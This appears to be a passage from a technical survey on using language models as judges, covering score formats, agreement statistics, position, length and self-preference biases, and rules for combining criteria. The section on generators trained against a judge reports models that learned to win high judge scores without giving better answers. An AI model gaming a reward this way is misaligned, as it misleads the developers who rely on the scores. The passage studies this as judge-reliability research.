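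Having the judge score without writing a critique saves tokens, but in one medical setting it raised the share of response pairs that GPT-OSS-20B scored as ties from 34.8 to 69.4 percent. Landesberg found no benefit from having the judge reason before scoring. On 300 requests, accuracy was 35 percent when the judge was asked to think step by step and 39 percent when it wasn't, a difference small enough to be chance, and the step-by-step version used about 45 times as many tokens. The order of the critique and the score probably matters less for a model that reasons at length before it prints anything.

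Scoring 16 candidates on ten criteria takes 160 calls if the judge sees each criterion separately, but only 16 if the whole rubric goes in one call. With the small judge, batching the criteria this way produced many more ties on scientific questions, raising them from 32.5 to 57.0 percent with one trained model and from 26.3 to 63.6 percent with the other. The small judge also answered "true" more often, especially for criteria in the early and middle parts of the rubric. GPT-OSS-20B's ties never rose by more than about 7 percentage points, so batching is more reasonable with a stronger judge.

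### Better judgments and better results

Training on more accurate judgments did not always produce better models. Marks from 0 to 10 lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy in all four settings, yet the models trained on them did better in seven of eight comparisons. A reward helps in training only if it differs between responses to the same question, and the marks differed more often. Ties don't fully explain the results, because with the small judge, putting the verdict before the critique produced more ties than the standard order in all four settings and still led to the best models after training.

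Many of these differences are small. Marks won 10 of 16 comparisons overall, and chance alone would produce at least 10 wins about 23 percent of the time. A protocol that works well for training may also work less well for selection, because training uses thousands of noisy rewards while a selection step depends on one set of scores.

Zhang and colleagues tested selection separately, on 200 medical and 200 scientific questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each wrote 4, 8, 20 or 40 responses to each question. GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct gave each response one overall score from 0 to 100, and the system chose the response with the highest score. The chosen responses beat a single response in all 32 combinations of generator, judge, subject and number of responses. The mean gain rose from 7.8 points with 4 responses to 17.2 points with 40, while the average quality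 of all the responses hardly changed.

That is good evidence that a judge can select well when it is given the criteria. The selecting judges had the rubric for each question, and the final grader, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the winners against the same rubric. Deployed systems often have no rubric for a given request. No person graded the winners, and one of the selecting judges belongs to the same model family as the grader. The test also used a single overall score, a protocol that the training comparisons did not include, so it does not show how the protocols in those comparisons rank for selection.

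### Reference answers in the prompt

A reference answer helps the judge even more than a rubric does, because the judge can check a candidate against a known solution instead of solving the problem itself. *JudgeStealer* lists a reference answer as an optional part of a judge's prompt, and the judges in *RealMath-Eval* rely on one when giving partial credit.

A system that already has a trusted answer seldom needs to choose among candidates, except in cases such as finding new proofs of a known theorem. Without a trusted answer, a stronger model has to write the reference that the judge uses. If that reference is wrong, the judge may mark down every correct candidate, and repeating the judgment will not remove the error. Even with a correct reference, the judge may penalise valid solutions that take a different approach, so the prompt should ask whether the candidate is correct, not whether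 it matches the reference.

### Using the probabilities behind a score

Before a judge prints a score, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The printed score keeps only one of these possibilities. Suppose a judge gives candidate A a 60 percent chance of a 4 and a 40 percent chance of a 5, and candidate B a 90 percent chance of a 4 and a 10 percent chance of a 5. If the system takes the likeliest score, both get a 4. The expected scores differ:

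A: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4

B: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.1

For a yes-or-no verdict, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no" as the score. This gives a graded score from a simple question.

Kwok and colleagues tested expected scores on Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The printed scores tied in 26.7 percent of comparisons between two attempts. Averaging 16 repeated judgments reduced this to 5.5 percent, while expected scores produced no ties even with one judgment. A single expected score ordered 74.7 percent of pairs correctly, about as many as the average of 16 printed scores. Averaging the expected scores of 16 judgments raised this to 77.5 percent. Splitting the question into three criteria also helped a little. Averaging the scores for all three ordered 78.3 percent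 of pairs correctly, compared with 75.2 to 76.4 percent for any one of them.

Using expected scores to remove ties can introduce wrong verdicts. Kwok and colleagues judged one pair of attempts at a database task 100 times. On a five-point scale, the printed scores were higher for the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. The expected scores were higher for the correct attempt 69 times and for the wrong one 31 times. Breaking the ties at random would have given the right verdict only about 56 times. However, the printed scores were never higher for the wrong attempt, so a system that can send ties to a stronger check may do better to keep them.

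Independent results also favour the method. In *JudgeMoE* (2026), which combines the outputs of several judges, probability-based scores gave a mean rank correlation of 0.310, compared with 0.263 for printed scores. *RubricRefine* (2026) reports that expected scores improved best-of-N selection on a benchmark of tool use. The method could not be used with OpenAI's o3-mini in that study, because the model does not expose token probabilities.

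A score such as 3.8 spans several tokens. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) points out that the probability of the first digit is then a poor guide to the whole number. Kwok and colleagues avoid this problem by labelling each of 20 score levels with a single letter.

Token probabilities are also an unreliable measure of confidence. When Landesberg asked a judge to state the probability that one candidate was better than another, the average calibration error was 0.12, compared with 0.27 for token probabilities.

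When a model's token probabilities are unavailable, averaging repeated scores is a substitute. In the 500-request subsample where the top two scores nearly always tied, Landesberg found that averaging five scores per candidate reduced those ties to 29 percent of requests and raised accuracy from 48.4 to 51.4 percent. Accuracy was 51.0 percent in a simulation that repeated scores only for the two leading candidates, and only when their scores were close, which took 7.7 calls per request instead of 20.

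### Which format to use

| Situation | Format to try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two candidates | Comparison in both orders, with ties allowed | Few ties, for only two calls |
| A handful of close candidates | Separate expected scores, tested against a round-robin on specific criteria | Neither format has won consistently |
| Sixteen or more candidates | Separate scores, then comparisons among the leaders | A full round-robin needs at least 120 calls |
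| The winner must also meet a fixed standard | Separate scores against a rubric | Winning a comparison does not make a candidate acceptable |
| Short candidates and very little money | The whole set in one prompt | One call, but little evidence on accuracy |

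## Judge errors that favour the wrong candidate

A judge makes two kinds of mistake, whatever format it uses. A random error changes from one call to the next, while a systematic error, or bias, stays the same:

judge's score = true quality + bias + random error

Averaging K independent calls divides the typical size of the random error by √K and leaves the bias untouched.

Suppose a judge picks the better of two candidates in 60 percent of calls. The majority verdict of 11 independent calls then picks it 75 percent of the time. On another pair, the worse candidate is longer, and the judge's bias toward long answers lowers its accuracy to 40 percent. Repeating the call now makes the choice worse, because the majority of 11 calls picks the better candidate only 25 percent of the time.

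### How much repetition helps

*The Coin Flip Judge?* measured random error by having two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6 percent of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same pair. These errors were concentrated in a minority of pairs. The median error rate per pair was 4 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 6 percent for GPT-4.1-mini, but each judge exceeded 20 percent on eight pairs. Verdicts tended to be least stable on coding, writing and reasoning tasks.

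A single judge call matched the majority verdict of all 50 calls 86.6 percent of the time. Reaching 90 percent agreement took about three calls, and 95 percent took 11. For the 15 least stable pairs, 90 percent agreement took 15 calls. These figures measure agreement with the judge's own majority verdict, which may be wrong.

Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the share of minority verdicts to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. The paper attributes the rest to small numerical differences in how the provider runs the model. Answer order could also be responsible, because the main experiment shuffled the order between calls. On one pair, GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts still split evenly at temperature 0, as they would if it always chose the answer in the same position. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, and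 repeating calls with one prompt cannot detect this kind of error.

When each answer was scored separately, repeated scores for the same answer also varied, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 on a ten-point scale. A one-point lead based on a single call per candidate is therefore weak evidence that the leader is better.

### Agreement beyond chance

Detecting bias usually requires reference labels. The most common measure, the percentage of verdicts that match the labels, can be high even when a judge hardly distinguishes good candidates from bad ones. Suppose a judge accepts or rejects 100 patches (the numbers are invented):

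| | Label: acceptable | Label: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Judge rejects | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The judge agrees with the labels on 85 patches, but accepting every patch would have done equally well. Cohen's kappa (κ) compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e, if the judge accepted and rejected at the same rates without looking at the patches:

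p_o = (80 + 5) / 100 = 0.85

p_e = 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = 0.07 / 0.22 = 0.32

A judge that agrees perfectly with the labels has a kappa of 1, and a judge that accepts everything has a kappa of 0. If the judge and the labels had each split evenly between the two verdicts, 85 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) calculated kappa for 21 judges from nine providers, as part of a study of about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot answers, the judges agreed with the experts on 79 to 85 percent of pairs, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. For every judge, kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than the agreement rate.

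Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between 85 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.48 to chance agreement, but chance cannot explain all of it. If the three possible verdicts (either answer or a tie) were equally common, 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Their agreement figure excludes pairs that the experts called ties, while their kappa appears to include them, so much of the gap probably comes from disagreement about ties.

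The differences between benchmarks matter more when choosing a judge. On JudgeBench, whose labels record whether answers are correct, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A judge that tracks people's preferences may therefore be a poor choice for picking correct solutions. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited reasoning for several models, so those models may do better in normal use.

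Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the labels fall in one category. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), ratings of the form of legal summaries matched exactly 78.6 percent of the time, yet kappa was −0.11. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason and reports alternatives such as PABAK, which for two verdicts is 2p_o − 1. But PABAK would be 0.70 both for the judge in the table and for one that accepted every patch. Publishing the full table of verdicts avoids this problem because readers can see how many bad candidates the judge accepted.

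### Position bias

A judge that compares two candidates may favour the one in a particular position. Running each comparison in both orders tests for this and gives two figures. Net position bias is how far the share of wins for the candidate shown first is from one half. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge picks a different candidate when the order is swapped. Both are necessary because a judge that favours the first position on some pairs and the second on others can have almost no net bias but a high flip rate.

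Norman and colleagues also repeated comparisons to measure how consistently each judge gave the same verdict, with 1 meaning perfect repeatability. Some of their results were:

| Judge | Repeatability (MT-Bench) | Net position bias (MT-Bench) | Flip rate (MT-Bench) | Flip rate (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
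| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had repeatability above 0.95 and position bias above 0.10. High repeatability does not rule out position bias, since a judge that always chose the first candidate would be perfectly repeatable. MiniMax M2.7 had little net bias but a high flip rate, although some of its flips were probably random.

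The two largest bias figures may be too high. If every verdict names a winner, net bias cannot exceed half the flip rate, because a pair with a stable winner gives one win to each position when judged in both orders. For Qwen 3 8B on MT-Bench, that limit is 0.095, about half the reported value. The way the study counted ties might explain the discrepancy. The flip rates alone still make Qwen 3 8B a risky judge for single comparisons.

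Random error can also cause reversals. If a judge picks candidate A with probability p regardless of order, two independent verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50 percent. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that 55.4 percent of verdicts reversed across judges from four older open-weight model families, and 78.8 percent for Google's Gemma 2. Both rates exceed 50 percent, so order must have influenced those verdicts.

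The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and call it a tie if the verdicts disagree. This removes a constant preference for one position, but it also discards any information in the judgements of pairs whose verdict changed with the order. Averaging the judge's probabilities across the two orders can save some of that information. Suppose the judge gives candidate A a 90 percent chance of being better when A comes first and 30 percent when it comes second. The verdicts conflict, but the average is 60 percent in A's favour. Scoring each candidate in a separate prompt avoids position bias. A listwise judge, which compares all the candidates in one prompt, needs several shuffled orders.

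### Length bias

Longer answers are sometimes better, so a judge that often chooses them is not necessarily biased. A fair test presents the same content at two lengths and counts how often the longer version wins. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, and GPT-4o-mini always preferred the elaborated answer. It also always preferred answers with headings and lists to plain ones with the same content. But it penalised obvious filler, so the bias is towards the appearance of substance rather than length itself.

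Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias on MT-Bench. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, including GPT-4o-mini. But this measure doesn't control for quality, so it can miss a preference for longer answers if those answers happen to be worse. The finding therefore doesn't contradict the result from pairs with equal content.

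To compare judges, Xu and colleagues built pools of 30 answers from true and false statements. Some answers were terse, and others had authoritative-sounding clauses that added no information. Exactly five answers in each pool were fully correct. The researchers ranked the answers from each judge's comparisons, with and without a statistical correction for elaboration. These are seven of the 15 judges:

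| Judge | Pools | Length coefficient | Best five found, uncorrected | Best five found, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 1.78 | 50% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | 1.32 | 60% | 87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0.98 | 56% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 0.46 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 0.14 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | 93% | 87% |

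Between two equally good answers, a judge with a coefficient of 1.78 would prefer the elaborated one about 86 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for a judge with a coefficient of 0.14. Xu and colleagues conclude that length bias is strong in cheap judges and absent in frontier ones.

The evidence for cheap judges is good, but the evidence for frontier judges comes from only one to three pools each. The task was also easy for the frontier judges because they could see which answers contained false statements, so elaboration had little chance to affect their choice. Candidates that are all correct, or all subtly wrong, would be a harder test. Judging both orders doesn't help with length bias, because the longer answer is still longer after the swap. In the same study, a majority vote over both orders found no more of the best answers than the uncorrected method did.

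### Why comparisons alone cannot correct the bias

It seems natural to collect many verdicts, estimate how much the judge likes length and subtract that amount. Xu and colleagues prove that this cannot work without further information. In their model, the log-odds that the judge prefers answer a, shown first, to answer b are

(q_a − q_b) + c(x_a − x_b) + p,

where q is an answer's quality, x is 1 if the answer is elaborated and 0 if it is terse, c is the judge's taste for elaboration, and p is its preference for the first position. Now add any number d to the quality of every elaborated answer and subtract d from c:

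(q_a + d·x_a) − (q_b + d·x_b) + (c − d)(x_a − x_b) = (q_a − q_b) + c(x_a − x_b)

If a judge favours elaborated answers, its comparisons can't show whether those answers are better or the judge is biased towards elaboration, because both explanations predict the same verdicts. Across 48 pools, changing the assumed size of this bias, c, did not change the best achievable fit at all, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Position bias can be separated from quality because the same two answers can be shown in both orders.

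Statistical software will still produce a "corrected" ranking, but only by assuming that quality and length are unrelated. In simulations, the correction did harm once the correlation between the two exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up. In SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings, longer summaries tended to be better, and the correction reduced the share of the best summaries found from 52 to 43 percent.

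A team can apply the correction only if the corrected scores agree with a small set of trusted reference labels at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With ten or more labels, this rule never applied a harmful correction in the 60 pools that Xu and colleagues tested, which puts the upper limit on its error rate at 6 percent. But even with 40 labels, it applied the correction in only 59 percent of the cases where length was misleading.

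The other option is to present the same content at two lengths. If the two versions are equal in quality, q cancels and the comparison measures c directly. They may not be equal, because an explanation that looks like padding to an engineer may be what a beginner needs. Someone has to check that the longer version adds nothing of value for its intended readers.

### Preference for the judge's own model family

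A judge may favour answers from its own model or from others in the same family. Counting how often it picks them is a poor test of this bias, because those answers may be better. In a study by Awuni and colleagues, judges from the Qwen family preferred Qwen's answers to those of other families by 16.0 points, while judges from the Yi family showed almost no preference for Yi's. But Qwen's answers were the strongest in the study and Yi's were the weakest, so the difference may reflect the quality of the answers rather than bias.

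A better test holds the answers fixed and changes the judge. Qwen's answers won 62.0 percent of the available support from the Qwen judge and 54.4 percent from the other judges, a difference of 7.6 points. For Yi's answers, the figures were 49.7 and 42.1 percent, also a difference of 7.6 points. The average difference over all four families was 6.7 points (95 percent interval, 5.3 to 8.4). Controlling for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs did not reduce the effect, although the human raters often disagreed with one another.

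*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. On average, a judge placed its own model's answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight judges showed this bias, and it persisted with and without a rubric. Part of the gap arises because the other judges pushed that answer down when they raised their own. If all eight were equally biased, each would have raised its own answer by about 1.07 places.

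Other studies find much less self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that a judge may vote for its own wrong answer because it finds the question hard. So they measured how often the judge voted for another model's wrong answer to the same question. This baseline accounted for 89.6 percent of the apparent self-preference across 37,448 pairs. The judges were mostly older open-weight models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 19.3 points, while Llama 3.1 8B showed almost no difference.

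*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no detectable own-family effect in three model families after subtracting human ratings and the scores of outside judges. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) designed a task meant to separate authorship from writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the source was hidden. Labelling a choice as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it.

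These results are compatible if the preference depends mostly on the text. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned higher probability to text from their own family, and controlling for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61 percent. Hiding the models' names is worth doing because labels can shift scores, but it doesn't change the writing style. The stronger remedy is to use a judge from a family that produced none of the candidates.

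The bias does the most harm when the candidates come from different models. If one model wrote them all, the bias raises their scores by roughly the same amount, which hardly changes the ranking but still matters when the scores are used for certification. A judge from the generator's family may also be prone to the same errors, and so accept them in the candidates.

### Generators trained against a judge

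When developers train a model with a judge's scores as rewards, the model can learn the judge's errors along with its standards, and the candidates it later writes may score too high because of those errors.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate the scores of a reference judge, gpt-oss-120b. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. The researchers then used these judges to train other models and had the reference judge grade the results. When the small judge did not reason, its score became a misleading measure of progress, because the trained models' rewards kept rising while their scores from the reference judge began to fall.

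Models trained with the reasoning judges learned to earn high scores, including from the reference judge, without giving better answers. The scores had suggested that these judges solved the problem, but the researchers found otherwise when they read the outputs. The high scores carried over to a judge that had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing portion of a public benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 as its judge, a small Llama 3.1 8B model trained this way won about 90 percent of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much stronger models.

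An ordinary test of the judges would not have predicted this. On a fixed set of answers, the trained judges agreed with the reference judge to a similar extent whether or not they used reasoning, but the two kinds had very different effects in training. So a team has to repeat its audit with fresh candidates whenever the generator changes. If a language-model judge supplied the generator's rewards, a second language model, even one from another developer, is a weak source of reference labels.

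## Combining several scores into one ranking

When a judge scores several criteria, or several judges score the same candidate, the system needs a rule for combining the scores into one ranking. The choice of rule can affect which candidate ranks first, even if every score is right.

### Criteria, scales and weights

A criterion helps rank candidates if it matters to the person who made the request and the candidates differ on it. A requirement that every candidate meets may be essential, but it can't change the order. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested draft criteria on six sample responses and kept those that separated the responses and that two judges scored alike. The chosen criteria separated responses better and were scored more consistently, but 17.84 percent of them failed a check of whether they made sense for the task. Running that check first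 removed the bad criteria and kept most of the improvement.

Criteria can also depend on one another. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) points out that a plain weighted sum does not account for this. For example, a report that names the wrong cause of a fault can still get marks for explaining that cause clearly.

Before scores are added, every criterion must use a comparable range and run in the same direction, so that a higher number always means a better output. Otherwise, a response time in seconds will outweigh a mark out of ten. The simplest solution is to score every criterion from 0 to 10, with a written description of what the main levels mean.

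People usually set the weights by judgment. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which grades financial spreadsheets on up to 129 criteria, computes its weights with a fixed formula, but people chose the formula's constants. When all the criteria apply, the weights range from 0.08 percent for the right file extension to 10.36 percent for the accuracy of the final calculation.

For a rubric of pass-or-fail criteria, the usual composite is

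score = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of the positive weights.

In *LIFESEARCH*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) grade research reports this way, using weights between 0 and 1 set by expert annotators. Other rubrics add negative weights for faults such as a false claim. These count in the numerator but not the denominator, so a candidate that meets every positive criterion and has no faults scores 1.

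The formula extends to graded criteria. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, mark each criterion from 0 to 4 and give an example in which two positive criteria, with weights 10 and 5, score 4 and 2, and a fault with weight −10 scores 3:

100 × (10 × 4 + 5 × 2 − 10 × 3) / (4 × (10 + 5)) = 33.3

A candidate with enough faults scores below zero. Some systems raise negative scores to zero, which is harmless when reporting an average but makes all the worst candidates tie.

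### One set of marks, three winners

Suppose a judge marks three candidate answers on accuracy, completeness and style, and the developer has weighted these 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Three common ways to combine marks s₁, s₂, s₃ with weights w₁, w₂, w₃ that add up to 1 are:

weighted sum = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

weighted geometric mean = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × s₃^w₃

minimum = the lowest of s₁, s₂ and s₃

A fourth option is to apply a gate and then a weighted sum. Here the gate removes any candidate with an accuracy mark below 8.

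| Candidate | Accuracy | Completeness | Style | Weighted sum | Geometric mean | Minimum | Gate, then sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 | 10 | **7.0** | 6.3 | 4 | removed |
| B | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | **6.8** | **6** | removed |
| C | 9 | 4 | 5 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 4 | **6.7** |

Each candidate wins under at least one rule. The weighted sum picks A because its weights make one point of accuracy worth two and a half points of style, however low the accuracy already is. A weighted sum with any weights is unsuitable for a developer who would never accept that trade.

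The geometric mean penalizes low scores more than the arithmetic mean does. The United Nations Development Programme adopted it in 2010 for the Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, so that high income could no longer fully make up for poor health. *PRISM* (2025), which describes a system for searching financial documents, gives a second reason to use it. Multiplying all the scores on one criterion by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged, so it does not matter whether a criterion runs to 10 or to 100. But adding a constant can change the ranking, and a single zero reduces the whole score to zero, so a scale that starts at 1 can produce a different ranking from one that starts at 0.

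Under the minimum rule, a high score on one criterion cannot make up for a low score on another. The rule also ignores every score except a candidate's lowest, so A and C tie at 4 even though their strengths are opposite. With many criteria, it tends to select the candidate that avoided an unlucky low mark from the judge.

*MatrixReward* (2026) uses another rule, which rates each response by its distance from an ideal best and an ideal worst set of scores. In one group of responses, a weighted average gave one response 0.670 and another 0.623. With the same weights, the distance rule gave them 0.607 and 0.669, reversing their order. The two rules can therefore rank real outputs differently, but this example doesn't show which response was better.

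### Gates

A gate is suitable when strengths elsewhere cannot make up for failing a requirement. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) multiplies the weighted sum by 0 or 1, using 0 if a response fails any essential criterion outright or only partly satisfies two or more of them. Flaws in form, such as endless repetition, also set the score to zero.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a milder version that groups related criteria and awards a group's weight only if the response meets every criterion in it. A response that misses the critical item in a group can't make up for it by meeting the easy ones, but it can still earn credit from other groups.

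A small scoring error can change whether a candidate near a gate's threshold passes. If a judge's mark is as likely to be too high as too low, a candidate whose true accuracy is exactly 8 fails a gate at 8 about half the time. Errors also accumulate across gates. If errors are independent and a good candidate passes each of five gates 95 percent of the time, it passes all five only 77 percent of the time. Gates therefore work best for a few requirements that a program can check or that a judge rarely gets wrong. If no candidate passes, the system can escalate the request.

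Several judges can vote on whether an answer passes a gate. *MoveBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tests fitness and health advice with three judges and gives an answer zero if at least two flag it as unsafe. Suppose each judge misses 20 percent of unsafe answers, wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones, and makes its errors independently. Requiring two flags would let through 10.4 percent of unsafe answers and reject 0.7 percent of safe ones. Rejecting on a single flag would let through only 0.8 percent of unsafe answers but reject 14.3 percent of safe ones. When an unsafe answer can injure someone and other candidates are available, rejecting on a single flag may be better.

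### Stated weight and actual influence

Criteria with equal weights don't necessarily have equal influence. If the criteria are uncorrelated and each has standard deviation σ across the candidates, criterion i supplies this share of the variance in the weighted sum:

share of i = wᵢ²σᵢ² / (w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + …)

If two uncorrelated criteria have equal weights and standard deviations of 3 and 0.5, the first accounts for 9 / (9 + 0.25), or 97 percent, of the variance in the combined score. With weights of 0.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second, the first still accounts for 69 percent. For selection, the relevant standard deviations are those among candidates for the same request.

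Rescaling each criterion to give its marks the same spread is an obvious remedy, but with few candidates it can change the winner for poor reasons. In the example above, if the lowest mark on each criterion becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, A and C tie at 0.50 and B comes last with 0.49. If the system instead subtracts each criterion's average and divides by its standard deviation, C wins narrowly. Both methods make a candidate's score depend on the others in the set, so adding a weak candidate can reorder the rest. Rescaling also magnifies trivial differences when all the candidates are almost equally good on a criterion.

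Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measured a related effect. Their judge answers yes or no for each criterion, and the score is the log of the probability of "yes" minus the log of the probability of "no". They define a criterion's gain as the difference between its average score when a response meets the criterion and when it doesn't. If two criteria are equally weighted, one with twice the gain has twice the effect on the total. With the small model Mistral-7B as judge, gains averaged 22.0 with a standard deviation of 9.3. With equal weights, a criterion whose gain is one standard deviation above the average would have about two and a half times the influence of one whose gain is a standard deviation below it.

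Fan and colleagues then used the true labels to give every criterion the same gain. This lowered the share of candidate sets that the judge ranked entirely correctly from 75.3 to 70.3 percent on one dataset and from 14.9 to 12.4 percent on another. The reason is that a criterion often has a small gain because the judge can hardly tell whether a response meets it, and dividing by that small gain magnifies the judge's random errors along with the signal.

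Their alternative leaves moderate scores alone and limits extreme ones. For each request, it divides all the scores into a low and a high cluster, takes the median of each, and moves any score outside those two medians to the nearer one. Fan and colleagues compared this clipping with four other rules by how often the winner was one of the best candidates (in percent):

| Rule | Mistral-7B, PointRubric | Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 |
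|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 87.1 | 72.2 | 96.2 | 91.0 |
| Yes or no | 68.1 | 54.1 | 95.0 | 87.5 |
| Probability of "yes" | 89.9 | 71.7 | 96.6 | 90.6 |
| Wins and losses on each criterion | 85.2 | 68.5 | 95.9 | 91.3 |
| Clipped scores | 90.2 | 73.6 | 97.4 | 92.7 |

Clipping came first in all four columns, but never by more than 1.5 points. Switching from the weaker judge to the stronger one raised the accuracy of raw scores on RubricHub-6 by almost 19 points. Reducing a weak judge's scores to yes or no was the clearest mistake, and it produced many ties. The candidates in RubricHub-6 were chosen to meet different numbers of criteria, so they were probably easier to separate than ordinary repeated samples.

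### How much the weights matter

The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the classic case for equal weights in 1979, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. He argued that adding standardised predictors with equal weights often forecasts outcomes, such as students' grades, better than experts do. Equal weights also predict new cases about as well as weights fitted by regression, because fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the data. Someone still has to choose relevant predictors and know whether higher or lower values of each are better.

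Weights make little difference when the criteria rise and fall together. Suppose two criteria have equal spread, and one composite weights them 0.5 and 0.5 while another weights them 0.8 and 0.2. If the criteria have a correlation of 0.8, the two composites have a correlation of 0.98. This falls to 0.86 when the criteria are uncorrelated, and to 0.49 when their correlation is −0.8. Weights therefore matter most when candidates that score higher on one criterion score lower on another, as with A and C. Such trade-offs are likely among the leading candidates, since a candidate that was worse on every criterion would not be among them.

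Qian and colleagues tested rules of combination while keeping the criteria and the judges' verdicts the same. Their baseline gave each criterion an importance from 1 to 5 and took the weighted average. They compared it with combining scores up a hierarchy of criteria, with another weighting scheme, and with both together. The percentages of pairs in which the preferred response scored higher were:

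| Rule | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-GA as judge | Llama 3.1 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 73.20 | 73.00 |
| Hierarchy | 72.60 | 71.33 |
| Other weights | 72.20 | 73.27 |
| Hierarchy and other weights | 72.53 | 71.33 |

No alternative helped with both judges, and the only gain was 0.27 points. In separate tests, replacing criteria generated from the request alone with more carefully built ones raised accuracy on five of six benchmark sets, by up to 7 points. This suggests that a team should work on the criteria before the weights. But the baseline already had importance weights, so the study does not show that equal weights would have done as well.

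Fan and colleagues compared equal weights with the official weights in PointRubric, using five rules and two judges. The official weights ranked more candidate sets perfectly than equal weights did in four of the ten combinations of rule and judge, fewer in four, and the same number in two. Weights learned from labelled data did better than equal weights in nine of the ten. However, the test based the correct ranking on the number of criteria each candidate met. This favours equal weights, because a candidate that met one vital criterion ranked below one that met two minor ones. The test therefore cannot show whether the official weights reflect what users value.

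### Panels of judges and shared errors

Averaging several judges reduces their errors only to the extent that the errors differ. If k judges have errors with the same variance σ², and every pair of judges has an error correlation of ρ, then

variance of the average error = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

As k grows, this approaches ρσ² instead of zero. Dividing σ² by this variance gives the number of independent judges that would be equally precise:

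effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

| Error correlation | 3 judges | 9 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.8, averaging nine judges reduces the typical error by only about 9 percent compared with one judge, whereas averaging nine independent judges would reduce it by 67 percent. Averaging does not remove any bias that all the judges share.

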